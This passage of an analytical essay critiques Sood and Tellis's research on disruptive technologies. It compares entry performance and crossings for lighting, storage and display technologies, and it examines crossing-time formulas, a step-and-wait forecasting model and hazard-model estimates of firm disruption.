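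Neither hypothesis holds up. Newcomers introduced 47% of the technologies that started out worse than the incumbent technology and 58% of those that started out better, whereas the theory predicts a higher share among those that started out worse. Of the 19 technologies from newcomers, 8 started out worse, compared with 9 of the 17 from established firms.

These figures don't establish that newcomers tend to start out better, because the 95% interval for the 11-point gap between 47% and 58% runs from 22 points in the opposite direction to 43 points in the same direction. The evidence against the first hypothesis is stronger if it means a large majority. If newcomers introduced 80% of the technologies that enter from below, a sample of 17 would contain 8 or fewer from newcomers only about once in 400 tries, but if they introduced 60%, a count that low wouldn't be surprising.

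A defender of Christensen could fairly object to how Sood and Tellis classify firms. They count a firm as established if it was already competing in the market, however small its share. But Christensen's theory is about market leaders, which have profitable customers to protect. A firm with 2% of the market has almost as little to lose as a newcomer, yet Sood and Tellis group its technologies with those of the leaders. They also count RCA, a very large company, as a newcomer to lighting. They do record whether a firm was small, but they call a firm small only if it was founded to sell the new technology, as Edison Lamp Works was.

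They also credit each technology to whichever firm sold it first, even if several developed it together. Universal Display Corporation, for example, did much of the early research on organic LED screens, and its partners included Sony, Samsung, DuPont and Motorola. Under this rule, an established manufacturer could get credit for a technology that a newcomer mostly invented. The rule is consistent and easy to apply, but it measures only who reached the market first. Christensen's claim that newcomers led the industry in disruptive technologies also covers developing and adopting them.

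The first technology in each market also affects this comparison. A firm that opens a market should normally count as a newcomer, as Edison's did, because no firm is competing there yet. If all seven first technologies came from newcomers, then newcomers introduced only 12 of the other 29, and established firms introduced 17. Established firms would then be the more common source of new technologies once a market is under way, contrary to the usual story about complacent incumbents. In their summary for managers, Sood and Tellis report only that both kinds of firm introduced new technologies, which is about as much as anyone can say with numbers this small.

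## What happened in data storage, displays and lighting?

The three markets with the best-known histories followed different patterns. In displays, every major technology since the cathode-ray tube started with a coarser picture than the incumbent's. In data storage, new technologies alternated between entering above and below the incumbent's performance. In lighting, two of the five technologies were better than anything on sale when they arrived, and the one that leads today started thousands of times worse than the incumbent.

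Published entry dates are less certain than they look. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) lists first-sale years for 25 technologies, but it puts dot-matrix printers under data transfer and copper cables under desktop printers. It also dates organic LED (OLED) screens to 1971, about 26 years before anyone sold one. For lighting, it dates the first LED to 1965 and the first gas-discharge lamp to 1932, while a 2010 working paper by Sood and Tellis gives 1971 and 1908. The 1908 date is probably an error, since the working paper gives the same year for the arc-discharge lamp. Product specifications are a better guide where they survive, and they settle most cases because the gap between a new technology and the incumbent was usually large.

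### Lighting before the LED

Edison began selling incandescent bulbs in 1879. Tungsten filaments later made them about ten times as efficient, reaching nearly 10 lumens per watt in the 1920s, according to *Historical perspective on the physics of artificial lighting* (Weisbuch, 2018). Edison's carbon filament must therefore have produced about 1 lumen per watt.

The incumbent that Sood and Tellis left unnamed may have been the gas flame. Weisbuch puts later gas lamps with a glowing mantle at 2.2 lumens per watt, five times as much as gas lighting without one, so a plain gas flame gave about 0.4 lumens per watt. The bulb was more efficient than that only if a watt of electricity counts the same as a watt of gas. Early power stations wasted well over 90% of the energy in their coal, so a gas flame probably gave more light for the same fuel.

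The other candidate, the carbon arc lamp, was more efficient than Edison's bulb but far too bright for a living room, and a person or complicated machinery had to adjust its electrodes as they burned away. If the arc lamp was the incumbent, the bulb entered from below and won on secondary dimensions, because it gave a small, steady light and needed no attention.

Gas lighting then improved sharply with the mantle, a mesh of metal oxides that glows brightly in a flame. The Vienna opera house installed the first ones in 1891, and by 1913 factories were making 300 million a year. Weisbuch credits the mantle with keeping gas in use well into the first 50 years of electric lighting, mainly because gas lamps were cheaper to buy and run.

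The next technology, arc discharge, started out much better than the bulb. The American inventor Peter Cooper Hewitt made a glass tube, over a metre long, in which current passed through mercury vapour. According to Lamptech, a website on the history of lamps, the 1901 model produced 6,900 lumens from 385 watts, or 17.9 lumens per watt, before losses in the rest of the circuit. Lamptech also quotes Cooper Hewitt's 1902 claim that his lamp was at least eight times as efficient as an ordinary bulb, which would put the bulbs of the time at about 2 lumens per watt.

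Sood and Tellis use 1908 as the year of entry, while Grace's Guide's *Cooper Hewitt Electric Co* dates the company to 1902. The exact year doesn't matter here, because even the tungsten bulbs of the 1920s, at nearly 10 lumens per watt, would have been well behind.

The mercury lamp gave worse colour than the bulb. Its light contained almost no red, so people looked ill under it. Cooper Hewitt tried coating the reflectors with a pink fluorescent dye. He also wired carbon-filament bulbs into the circuit to supply the missing red, which made the lamp somewhat less efficient. He expected it to sell where economy mattered more than appearance. The lamp entered above incumbent performance but still began in a niche, which Christensen's theory predicts only for products with worse performance.

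Gas-discharge lamps also entered above incumbent performance. On 28 June 1932 Philips lit a stretch of Dutch road between Beek and Geleen with thirty low-pressure sodium lamps, the first commercial installation according to Lamptech. Lamptech's *Early Sodium Lamp Designs* lists the first model at 4,000 lumens for 82 watts. That is 49 lumens per watt, nearly three times as much as Cooper Hewitt's tube. Fluorescent tubes, the other main kind of gas-discharge lamp, followed later in the decade at about 35 lumens per watt, also more than Cooper Hewitt's tube.

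Sood and Tellis's classification of these lamps conflicts with their own definitions, though. They define arc-discharge lamps as working at high pressure and gas-discharge lamps as working at low pressure. Cooper Hewitt's tube held a little mercury vapour in an otherwise high vacuum, so it was a gas-discharge lamp by their definition. Arc discharge would then begin with the high-pressure mercury lamps of the 1930s. Edison Tech Center's *The Mercury Vapor Lamp* gives that type a range of 30 to 60 lumens per watt, and the first ones were probably near the bottom of it, below Philips's sodium lamp. If so, one of the two lighting technologies counted as entering from above entered from below.

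### Did arc and gas lamps trade the lead?

Sood and Tellis present gas-discharge and arc-discharge lamps as a clear case in which the lead changed more than once. They report that gas discharge stagnated for many years while arc discharge improved every few years and overtook it. After almost twenty years, a large improvement put gas discharge back in front.

The record of individual lamps doesn't fit well with the claim that gas discharge lost the lead and then regained it. Sood and Tellis credit the first gas-discharge lamp to Philips, and the later paper dates it to 1932, which points to the low-pressure sodium lamp. According to Lamptech's *The Low Pressure Sodium Lamp*, last updated in 2011, that lamp has been the most efficient light source on the market since 1932. If gas discharge includes sodium lamps, then it never lost the lead.

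Sodium lamps also kept improving. A 1943 Philips catalogue, which Lamptech reproduces, lists models at 60 to 76 lumens per watt. In 1959 the British manufacturer AEI Mazda launched a 200-watt lamp that Lamptech describes as the first light source on sale to reach 100 lumens per watt. By 1985 engineers were publishing results for lamps at 200 lumens per watt, according to a bibliography on Lamptech.

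The best arc-discharge lamps never reached that efficiency. High-pressure sodium lamps, which came out in the mid-1960s, give 80 to 140 lumens per watt according to Edison Tech Center's *Sodium Lamp*, or up to 150 according to Weisbuch. A good high-pressure lamp can be more efficient than a poor low-pressure one, but Sood and Tellis compare only the best products of each type.

Two things could explain the reversals they report. They may have missed some of the mid-century sodium lamps, so gas discharge would seem not to improve until the next lamp they found. Or they may have relied on fluorescent tubes for part of the period. Tubes improved from about 35 lumens per watt to between 60 and 100, while arc discharge moved from mercury lamps, at 30 to 60, to high-pressure sodium lamps, at 80 or more. These ranges overlap so much that the lead could easily have changed several times.

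The second explanation partly fits what buyers wanted, because sodium lamps hardly competed with fluorescent tubes for the same rooms. Light is measured in lumens by weighting it according to the eye's sensitivity. That sensitivity peaks in the green, at 555 nanometres, and low-pressure sodium lamps emit almost all their light nearby, at 589. This makes them very efficient, but everything under them looks orange or grey, so cities used them for roads. Still, the arc and gas reversals are doubtful by Sood and Tellis's own rule, and these two technologies account for both lighting cases among the four repeated crossings they count.

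### Microwave lamps and LEDs

Microwave lamps entered below the performance of existing lamps and stayed below it. The Philips lamp that Sood and Tellis count as a microwave lamp has an induction coil inside the bulb, which matches the QL lamp of 1991, though the QL actually ran on radio waves of much lower frequency than microwaves. It gave about 6,000 lumens for 85 watts, or 70 lumens per watt. By then, low-pressure sodium lamps had reached 200 lumens per watt and good fluorescent tubes nearly 100.

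The QL lamp lasted a long time because it had no electrodes, which are usually the part of a discharge lamp that wears out. Owners of tunnels and high-ceilinged halls would pay for that, because changing a lamp there can cost more than the lamp itself. Efficiency barely changed afterwards. When Sood and colleagues fit a constant growth rate to each technology, they found that microwave lamps improved by about 1% a year.

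The same method gives an improvement rate of about 14% a year for LEDs, compared with 2% or 3% for the older lamps. The incumbent in 1968 was the low-pressure sodium lamp, which had already passed 100 lumens per watt. The first LED produced roughly 0.03 lumens per watt, less than 1/3,000 as much.

White LEDs gave about 5 lumens per watt when they went on sale in 1996. They passed fluorescent tubes around 2010 but took longer to catch the sodium lamp, the best lamp on the market. In 2018 Weisbuch gave LEDs and sodium lamps the same maximum, 200 lumens per watt. The best LED lamps for homes now reach 210, according to the IEA, so LEDs took half a century to overtake sodium lamps, counting from the first sale of any LED. Their real lead is larger than 5%, because figures for sodium lamps usually leave out the power lost in the separate device that controls the current.

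The LED's lead in efficiency probably won't grow much. A study summarised by Inside Lighting (2025) found that LED efficiency rose by about 10 lumens per watt each year, faster than any earlier lighting technology. But it also found that several of the main sources of loss are within ten percentage points of their physical limits.

LEDs have a clearer advantage over older lamps on secondary measures. Weisbuch gives them an average life of 50,000 hours, compared with 1,000 for an incandescent bulb and 10,000 to 20,000 for discharge lamps. LEDs contain no mercury and reach full brightness immediately, whereas many discharge lamps need minutes to warm up and can't restart while hot. Even the first LEDs were tiny and lasted for years, which made them suitable for indicator lamps.

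### Data storage

The first incumbent in computer storage was the punched card. A standard IBM card had room for 960 holes on about 24 square inches, or 40 bits per square inch. IBM's first disk drive, the RAMAC of 1956, stored about 2,000 bits per square inch, 50 times as much, so magnetic storage entered above the punched card in storage density. (Sood and colleagues date magnetic storage to 1937, before there were electronic computers to use it.) The drive could also fetch any record within about a second, without anyone sorting through a deck of cards.

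Semiconductor memory entered below disks in storage density. Sood and Tellis define it as static memory, in which each bit occupies a small circuit of four or six transistors. Intel's first product, in 1969, was a chip of this kind that held 64 bits. The best disks of the day stored about 220,000 bits per square inch. At that density, 64 bits would fit into a fifth of a square millimetre, and the chip was many times larger. Buyers wanted it for its speed. It could deliver a bit in well under a millionth of a second, while a disk took tens of thousandths of a second.

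Optical storage entered with far higher storage density than anything else. The compact disc went on sale in 1982, at first for music. It holds about 650 megabytes on 13 square inches of recorded surface, or 50 megabytes per square inch. IBM's leading disk drive at the time, the 3380, stored about 1.5 megabytes per square inch. The disc was also cheap to copy, since a factory could press one in seconds, but customers couldn't record on it.

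Magneto-optical discs solved that problem but stored data less densely. A laser heats a spot on the disc so that a magnet can reverse its magnetization, and a weaker laser reads the result, so customers could erase and rewrite their data. Sood and colleagues date the technology to 1986. The standard cartridges that reached the market about two years later held around 325 megabytes on each side, or roughly 25 megabytes per square inch. That was much denser than the hard disks of the late 1980s but only half as dense as a compact disc, so magneto-optical storage entered below incumbent performance.

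Hard disks then caught up with the compact disc, and the lead changed hands more than once:

| Year | Newest optical disc | Optical, megabytes per square inch | Best hard disks, megabytes per square inch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Compact disc | 50 | 1.5 |
| 1995 | Compact disc | 50 | About 100 |
| 1996 | DVD | 350 | About 170 |
| 2003 | Blu-ray | 1,900 | About 8,000 |

Magnetic storage took the lead in the mid-1990s, lost it to the DVD in 1996, and regained it for good within about two years. By the time Blu-ray arrived, magnetic storage was too far ahead for a new optical format to catch up.

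Sood and colleagues model the improvement of magnetic and optical storage as a series of steps separated by waits. Their estimates imply that magnetic storage improved by about 40% every 15 months, while optical storage density multiplied by 3.6 about every eleven years. An optical format has to stay fixed for years so that every disc works in every player, which gives hard disks plenty of time to catch up.

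Flash memory is the semiconductor technology that now competes with disks. It stores data by trapping electric charge in a transistor, and it keeps the data when the power is off, unlike the static memory of 1969. Sood and colleagues date semiconductor storage to 2002, which makes sense only if they mean flash products such as memory sticks. It entered below disks on that date too, since a flash chip then stored around 600 megabytes per square inch and the best hard disks stored several thousand. But flash was small, used little power and had no moving parts, so a music player that used it could survive being dropped.

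Flash passed disk around 2016. In February of that year, engineers at the chipmaker Micron described a chip that stored nearly 350 gigabytes per square inch, about twice as much as the densest hard disks on sale. They had stopped relying on smaller transistors and stacked them in layers instead. The gap has since widened a great deal, as products from 2024 and 2025 show:

| Storage medium | Example | Approximate gigabytes per square inch |
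|---|---|---|
| Flash | Kioxia's two-terabit chip | 1,800 |
| Hard disk | Seagate's 36-terabyte drive | 200 |
| Magnetic tape | 30-terabyte LTO-10 cartridge | 1.5 |

These densities are each product's capacity divided by its recording area. An LTO-10 cartridge, for instance, contains about a kilometre of half-inch tape, or some 20,000 square inches. Tape and disk count as one technology, so magnetic storage's trajectory is based on disk alone.

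Flash has been denser than disk and tape for about ten years without driving either off the market. Disks still outsell flash for bulk storage in data centres because a terabyte of disk costs several times less. Tape is less than a hundredth as dense as disk, but it still sells because it is cheap and uses no power on the shelf.

### Displays

The primary dimension for displays is pixels per square inch. The cathode-ray tube, which draws a picture by sweeping an electron beam across a glowing screen, replaced a spinning disk with holes in it. Mechanical television sets of around 1930 built their picture from 30 lines, while the electronic sets that went on sale in Britain in 1936 used a 405-line system. The electronic sets' larger screens spread the lines out, but not nearly enough to cancel the difference. The cathode-ray tube therefore entered above the incumbent's performance, but none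 of its successors did.

The starting figure for liquid-crystal displays (LCDs) means little. These screens use a thin layer of liquid crystal to block light or let it through. Sood and colleagues date them to 1967, but RCA, whose engineers developed them, first showed one to the public in 1968. Most early products were watches and calculators, whose displays had no pixels and formed each digit from seven bars. Unlike cathode-ray tubes, these displays were thin and could run for months on a small battery.

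LCDs needed about 25 years to compete with cathode-ray tubes as computer monitors. According to Sood and colleagues, LCDs first took the lead in resolution in 1996. Sony kept investing in cathode-ray tubes and brought out a flat-screen version of its Trinitron. Cathode-ray tubes then regained the lead for a few years before losing it decisively in 2001.

The last date is consistent with IBM's 22-inch LCD monitor, which went on sale in 2001 and had 9.2 million pixels, or about 41,600 per square inch. Good colour cathode-ray tube monitors had about 14,000 per square inch. But IBM's monitor was a specialist machine that cost more than many cars, so it is weak evidence of what an ordinary buyer could get.

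The growth rates make Sony's decision look less foolish. In Sood and colleagues' fitted curves, LCD resolution rises by about 23% a year and cathode-ray tube resolution by about 21%, so a manager in 1998 could reasonably have thought that either technology might still win. But tubes could not match LCDs for thinness. Sony eventually sought a joint venture with Samsung, which had backed LCDs, to get its own supply.

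Plasma screens consist of tiny cells of gas that glow when a voltage is applied across them. Sood and colleagues date the first sale to 1984, but the University of Illinois's PLATO teaching terminals already had plasma screens in 1972. Those had 60 pixels per inch in each direction, or 3,600 per square inch. In 1972 Tektronix was also selling a monochrome cathode-ray terminal that could plot more than 13,000 points per square inch. Whichever date is used, plasma screens entered with lower resolution than cathode-ray screens already offered.

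Plasma's main attraction was screen size. A cathode-ray tube gets deeper and much heavier as it gets wider, but a plasma panel can be made larger without getting thicker. The 42-inch plasma televisions of the late 1990s had only about 540 pixels per square inch, far fewer than a desk monitor, but people watch televisions from farther away, so the difference was less noticeable. Plasma never led in pixel density, and it had few advantages left once LCDs could be made just as large. The main manufacturers stopped production around 2014.

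OLED screens use a thin layer of organic material that glows when current passes through it. Pioneer sold the first one in 1997, as the display of a car stereo, and Sony sold the first OLED television in 2007. Sony's 11-inch screen had about 10,000 pixels per square inch, a quarter of what IBM's LCD monitor had offered six years earlier, but the panel was only 3 millimetres thick. Each pixel makes its own light, so an OLED screen needs no lamp behind it and uses almost no power to show black. Sood and Tellis list low power use and convenience as the new dimensions that OLED brought to the market.

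OLED has since passed LCD in pixel density, at least in screens that sit close to the eye. Apple's Vision Pro headset, released in 2024, has more than 11 million OLED pixels per square inch. The sharpest LCD phone, a Sony model from 2015, had about 650,000.

The current newcomer is microLED, which builds each pixel from microscopic LEDs made of the same kind of material as an LED lamp. It is brighter than OLED and should last longer, because its inorganic materials degrade more slowly. One of the first products was a Sony video wall that went on sale in 2017. Its pixels were 1.26 millimetres apart, or about 400 per square inch, when phone screens already had hundreds of thousands. MicroLED therefore entered with a pixel density about a thousand times lower than that of phone screens.

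MicroLEDs can be made much smaller than those in video walls. The Chinese firm JBD now sells microLED panels for smart glasses with pixels 4 thousandths of a millimetre apart, or 40 million per square inch. That is more than three times as dense as the Vision Pro's screens, though each panel shows a single colour, so a full-colour picture needs three. If smart glasses had come before video walls, microLED might well have entered above incumbent performance.

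### All the entries in one table

Of these 14 technologies, five entered above incumbent performance and nine below it. An asterisk means the classification is based on indirect evidence, because there is no reliable starting figure or no clear incumbent to compare the technology with.

| Technology | First sale | Performance at first sale | Incumbent's performance | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
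| **Lighting (lumens per watt)** | | | | |
| Incandescent* | 1879 | About 1 | Gas flame about 0.4; carbon arc higher than 1 | Below, as Sood and Tellis code it |
| Arc discharge | 1901–1908 | 18 | 2 to 10 (incandescent) | Above, if Cooper Hewitt's tube counts |
| Gas discharge | 1932 | 49 | 18 (mercury tube) | Above |
| LED | 1968 | 0.03 | Over 100 (sodium) | Below |
| Microwave | 1991 | 70 | 200 (sodium) | Below |
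| **Storage (per square inch)** | | | | |
| Magnetic | 1956 (first disk drive) | 250 bytes | 5 bytes (punched card) | Above |
| Semiconductor* | 1969 | Far less than the disk | 27 kilobytes (disk) | Below |
| Optical | 1982 | 50 megabytes | 1.5 megabytes (disk) | Above |
| Magneto-optical | About 1988 | 25 megabytes | 50 megabytes (compact disc) | Below |
| **Displays (pixels per square inch)** | | | | |
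| Cathode-ray tube* | 1930s | 405 lines | 30 lines (scanning disk) | Above |
| Liquid crystal* | Around 1970 | No pixels in most early products | Cathode-ray tube | Below |
| Plasma | 1972 | 3,600 | Over 13,000 (cathode-ray tube) | Below |
| OLED* | 1997 | 10,000 in the first television (2007) | 41,600 (LCD, 2001) | Below |
| MicroLED | 2017 | 400 | Hundreds of thousands (LCD and OLED) | Below |

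## How often do the trajectories cross, and does a low start decide the outcome?

A low start did not decide the outcome in lighting, storage or displays. LEDs, liquid-crystal screens and flash memory all started below the incumbent and later overtook it, while plasma screens and microwave lamps never did. The textbook picture of two S-curves fits only the technologies that overtook the incumbent, and only where the lead changed once.

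### Counting the crossings

In their 2005 article, Sood and Tellis counted crossings for the same ten pairs of successive technologies. Four pairs crossed once, three crossed several times and three never crossed.

The textbook picture requires a single crossing, so it fits at most four of the ten. It may fit fewer, because it also requires the new technology to start below the incumbent, and some of the four may have started above it and then fallen behind for good.

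Among the pairs that crossed, the first crossing came after 6.3 years on average. The three pairs that never crossed had coexisted for 14.6 years, but they may have needed more time, since the 6.3-year average leaves out any slow pairs that had not yet crossed.

If every pair instead had the same chance of a first crossing in any given year, that chance would be about 8%. The seven pairs that crossed took about 44 years in total to do so, and the other three were tracked for about 44 years in total, which gives seven first crossings in 88 years. At that rate, 31% of pairs would still not have crossed after 14.6 years, which is very close to the three in ten observed. Those three pairs may just not have crossed yet.

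In their larger study of 36 technologies, Sood and Tellis found four cases of repeated overtaking, two in computer memory and two in lighting. Repeated overtaking looks like the exception, since 20 of the 36 technologies overtook the incumbent at some point. But the count of four could be too high or too low. The lighting cases are doubtful because gas discharge supposedly regained a lead that its low-pressure sodium lamps probably never lost.

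The count also leaves out monitors, although Sood and colleagues describe cathode-ray tubes regaining the lead from LCDs for a few years. The 2005 article reported three pairs of technologies with several crossings in memory, printing, monitors and data transfer. The larger study has only two in those fields, and the missing pair may well be the monitors.

Leads in sales were more durable. Sood and Tellis found no market in which one technology overtook another in sales and then lost that lead. They also found no repeated firm disruption.

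### Crossing times under steady growth

If both technologies improve at constant rates, the date of the crossing follows from three facts: how far behind the new technology starts, how fast it improves, and how fast the old one improves. Let the old technology start at performance A and grow at rate a, and the new one start at B and grow at rate b. They meet when:

A × e^(at) = B × e^(bt)

Taking logarithms and solving for the time t gives:

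t = ln(A / B) / (b − a)

The rates here are continuous, meaning that growth compounds at every instant, so a rate of 40% a year produces 49% growth over twelve months.

If a new technology starts at 10% of the incumbent's performance and grows at 40% a year, compounded continuously, while the incumbent grows at 15%, it catches up after 9.2 years. That is the natural logarithm of 10 (2.30) divided by the difference in growth rates (0.25). By then the incumbent is about four times as good as it was at the start, and the new technology is about forty times as good as it was.

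These rates are realistic. Sood and colleagues estimate long-run growth in resolution of 41% a year for inkjet printers and 16% for laser printers. They also report that inkjets had the lowest performance when introduced but still became the dominant printer technology.

The size of the initial gap matters less than one might expect, because it enters the formula through a logarithm. If the new technology started at 1% of the incumbent's performance instead of 10%, it would take twice as long to catch up, not ten times as long. The incumbent's growth rate can matter much more:

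| Incumbent's growth rate | Years until the crossing |
|---|---|
| 15% | 9.2 |
| 25% | 15.4 |
| 35% | 46 |
| 40% | Never |

A forecaster who knows the starting gap exactly can still misdate the crossing by decades if the growth rates are slightly wrong. Sood and colleagues' fitted rates are 13% a year for LEDs and 2% for gas-discharge lamps. The first LED was about 3,300 times less efficient than the sodium lamps of 1968, so the formula puts the crossing 74 years later, in 2042. LEDs actually needed about 50 years, so their average growth rate over that period must have been nearer 18%, five points above the fitted rate.

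The formula has also been used to forecast sales. Benson and Magee (2018), in *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making*, propose that buyers start switching in large numbers around when the two technologies match in performance. They draw on earlier work that found improvement rates from 3.1% to 65% a year across technologies, and on a method for estimating a rate from patents when nobody has measured it directly. Because the rates are uncertain, they forecast a range of years for the crossing.

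Benson and Magee tested their hypothesis on music and video, which the internet began to deliver in place of discs sent by post. They measured performance as the amount of music or video that a dollar could deliver. For a posted disc, which weighs less than an ounce in its sleeve, the price of a stamp determines that amount. They conclude that both cases support their hypothesis. But both are easy cases, because engineers can do little to improve the posting of a disc, so a forecaster only has to predict how fast internet delivery will improve.

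With constant rates, the trajectories of two technologies can cross at most once. The formula can therefore explain the four pairs in the 2005 article that crossed once and the three that never did, but not the three that crossed several times.

### Jumps and waits

A technology's performance trajectory often stays flat for years, then jumps when somebody launches a better product. Sood and colleagues built a model of this pattern, called Step And Wait, and fitted it to 25 technologies in six markets, including car batteries. Their data covered 804 technology-years.

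The model has one part for the size of each jump and another for the wait before the next one:

expected jump = M × u × e^(effects of other factors)

expected wait = K × v × e^(effects of other factors)

M and K are the same for every technology, while u and v capture each technology's typical jump in performance and typical wait between jumps. Sood and colleagues assume that each technology's u and v come from a distribution common to all 25, so estimates for a technology with little history can draw on data from the rest. The other factors include the year of introduction, the number of competing technologies and the length of earlier waits. To forecast a trajectory, they add the expected wait to the date of the technology's last jump, raise performance by the expected jump, and repeat from there.

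The estimates measure jumps on a logarithmic scale, so each jump multiplies performance by some factor. They differ greatly between technologies. Incandescent bulbs improved by about 12% every 20 years, while fibre-optic cables became about nine times as fast every 1.9 years.

Staircases can cross many times even when neither technology is improving faster than the other. Suppose technology A starts at 1 and quadruples every ten years, and technology B starts at 0.8 and doubles every five years:

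| Years | A | B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 1 | 0.8 | A |
| 5–10 | 1 | 1.6 | B |
| 10–15 | 4 | 3.2 | A |
| 15–20 | 4 | 6.4 | B |
| 20–25 | 16 | 12.8 | A |
| 25–30 | 16 | 25.6 | B |

The lead changes five times before year 30, when A jumps to 64 and retakes it. Yet the performance of both technologies quadruples every decade. If they improved smoothly at that rate, B would stay at 80% of A's performance and the two would never cross.

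The number of crossings also depends on when the researcher stops collecting data. A study ending in year 8 would record B as a textbook case of a technology that started slightly worse than the incumbent and overtook it once. Four more years of data would show that A lost its lead only briefly.

Repeated crossings are likely only while the two long-run trends are within about one jump of each other. That period is short when the growth rates are far apart. With fourfold jumps and rates that differ by 25 percentage points, the trends move a full jump apart in five or six years. The fitted growth rates of LCDs and cathode-ray tubes differ by only two points, and a typical LCD jump was about 65%, so their trends would take 25 years to separate by one jump. This slow separation helps explain why the lead went back and forth between them.

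Sood and colleagues tested the model by hiding the last five years of data, 2005 to 2009, and forecasting them. Without the other factors, Step And Wait had a median error of 5%, compared with 8% for a logistic S-curve and 12% for steady exponential growth, but a forecast of no change had an error of only 6%. When they added the other factors to the models, Step And Wait was no better in percentage terms than the exponential or the S-curve, at 7% each, but it was still clearly ahead on their second measure, the absolute size of the error.

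The no-change forecast did well partly because the test covered only five years, and for 11 of the 25 technologies the estimated average wait for a jump is longer than that. The results are decent evidence that performance moves in jumps, but they give little reason to trust the model's dates for the next jump or the next crossing.

A flat stretch is also poor evidence that a technology has reached its limit. In *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve*, Christensen (1992) found that some firms got far more performance out of the same components than others did. He argued that progress may stall because managers forecast that a technology is maturing and stop investing in it. Optical lithography, which prints circuits on chips with light, outlasted many such forecasts.

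### Why old technologies come back

The best-known explanation for a late improvement in an old technology is that its makers deliberately work to improve it when a rival threatens it. Historians call this the "sailing-ship effect", after the claim that builders improved sailing ships more in the few decades after steamships appeared than in the centuries before. Utterback holds a version of this view, that an old technology reaches its peak only once a rival seriously threatens it.

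The effect is hard to establish, because an old technology's performance may jump after a rival arrives for unrelated reasons. Suppose it jumps at random, once every five years on average. Even if nobody working on it has noticed the rival, it has an 86% chance of jumping at least once in the ten years after the rival appears, so a historian looking for revivals would usually find one.

The people who improve an older technology do not always have a business to defend. The gas mantle made gas lighting competitive again soon after the electric bulb arrived, but its inventor, Carl Auer von Welsbach, was a chemist who had been studying rare-earth elements.

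Sood and colleagues' estimates also count against a general sailing-ship effect. The data favoured the hypothesis that competition spreads money and researchers too thinly, rather than the rival hypothesis that it spurs breakthroughs. As the number of competing technologies in a market rose, jumps in performance became smaller and the waits between them longer. The estimates average over new and old technologies, so a few old ones may still have responded as the sailing-ship story predicts.

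Daniel Snow, a business researcher, studied what he called the "last gasps" of old technologies. The usual explanation was that managers had invested urgently in the old technology, but Snow found that borrowing and retreat were also causes and had been overlooked. According to a summary by the management scholar Rita McGrath, his examples included steel bicycle frames after aluminium ones appeared, and processors with complex instruction sets after simpler "RISC" designs arrived.

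Borrowing means that engineers use advances developed for the new technology to improve the old one, so research funded by a rival can produce the old technology's next jump in performance. Intel's processors, for example, came to break their complex instructions into simple steps inside the chip, much as RISC designers had recommended.

When an old technology retreats, it gives up the uses it was worst at, so some of its apparent improvement comes only from dropping those uses from the average. Suppose it scores 10 in half its uses and 4 in the other half, for an average of 7. If the new technology takes over the second half, the old one's average rises to 10 even though it performs no better in any use. McGrath gives the example of large steel mills, whose financial results improved when minimills took the cheap end of the market. The improvement didn't last, and the industry later went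 through a massive restructuring.

This illusion can't explain the crossings that Sood and Tellis count, because their data follow the best product rather than the average one. In the example, the best score was 10 both before and after the retreat. Retreat can raise the best score only indirectly. Snow also found that firms that left some markets could concentrate on the rest, learn more about them and make better products.

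A firm can also choose to retreat. Adner and Snow (2010), in *Old technology responses to new technology threats*, distinguish "racing", in which a firm improves the old technology to try to hold off the new one, from "retreat", in which it moves the old technology to customers who still prefer it. They argue that staying with the old technology can be rational and needn't be a sign of bad management. When a rival arrives, it becomes clear which customers value something that only the old technology offers. Dot-matrix printers lost on resolution long ago, but they still sell to businesses that print multi-copy forms, because their pins strike hard enough to mark every layer.

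Sony's flat-screen Trinitron was an attempt to keep cathode-ray tubes competitive with newer displays. *Ensuring Market Entry or Survival During Disruptive Technology Innovation* (Chandrasekaran, Tellis and James, 2021) suggests that managers often don't have to choose between the old technology and the new one, because the two can coexist for a long time. A firm may avoid disruption by selling to people who use both.

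### Does a low start make firm disruption less likely?

Losing the lead in performance does not necessarily mean losing the market. Christensen's theory suggests that a new technology threatens the largest firm more when it starts with low performance, because managers ignore it until it is too late. Sood and Tellis tested this and reported the opposite.

They used a hazard model. The hazard of firm disruption is the chance that it happens in a given year if it hasn't happened yet. The model starts from a baseline hazard that changes with a technology's age, then multiplies it by e^c for each characteristic of the technology, where c is that characteristic's coefficient. A coefficient of zero leaves the hazard unchanged, and a negative one lowers it.

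The coefficient for entering below the incumbent was −2.60. Since e^(−2.60) is about 0.07, a technology that started low had a yearly hazard of disruption about 7% that of an otherwise similar one that started high. The 95% interval runs from about 2% to 32%. In the abstract of their final article, Sood and Tellis repeat that low starts significantly reduce the hazard of disruption, and add that technologies with low starts rarely disrupt firms.

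The working paper's own percentages give a different impression. Firm disruption followed 22% of the 36 technologies, which is 8. Technologies that started low and caused firm disruption make up 14% of the 36, which is 5. So five of the eight firm disruptions came from below. Sood and Tellis also report that newcomer firms with low starts caused 25% of firm disruptions, and that established firms caused 62%. Those figures are enough to fill in the whole table:

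| Share of technologies that caused firm disruption | Entered from below | Entered from above | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sold by a newcomer firm | 2 of 8 | 1 of 11 | 3 of 19 |
| First sold by an established firm | 3 of 9 | 2 of 8 | 5 of 17 |
| All | 5 of 17 | 3 of 19 | 8 of 36 |

Technologies that started low disrupted firms in only 29% of cases, but those that started high did so even less often, in 16%. The rate was higher for low starts among both newcomers and established firms.

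This doesn't prove that a low start helps. If the eight disruptions had been spread at random among the 36 technologies, low starters would have had at least five of them about 28% of the time. Some of the coding is also uncertain enough to affect the comparison. If two of the five disruptive low starters had been coded as high starters, the disruption rate would have been 20% for low starters and 24% for high starters, reversing the order.

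The model and the table could both be right, because they measure different things. The model compares technologies that are alike in age, price, order of entry and yearly improvement. If two technologies improve equally fast, the one that starts further behind is worse off. But technologies that start low may tend to improve faster, as LEDs did, and the table includes that advantage. A forecaster who knows only that a technology started low needs a figure more like the table's.

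This probably doesn't account for the whole discrepancy, though. In the raw counts, low starters caused firm disruption nearly twice as often as high starters, while in the model their hazard is about 14 times lower. Adjusting for other characteristics can reverse a result this much only if those characteristics are closely related to whether a technology starts low or high. Sood and Tellis checked and found very little overlap among their explanatory variables.

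### Eight disruptions and eleven parameters

The more likely problem is that the model has too many parameters for the data. The equation for firm disruption has 11 parameters of its own: six for the characteristics of the technology, four for the baseline and one for unexplained differences between technologies. Statisticians often want about ten events for each coefficient, and this equation has eight events in total. The 1,942 technology-years add little information because nearly all of them contain no event.

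With so few events, very different coefficients can fit the data about equally well, and one unusual technology can determine whether a coefficient is positive or negative. When Sood and Tellis let the effect of one characteristic depend on another, the software couldn't find a solution, which they attributed to the small number of events.

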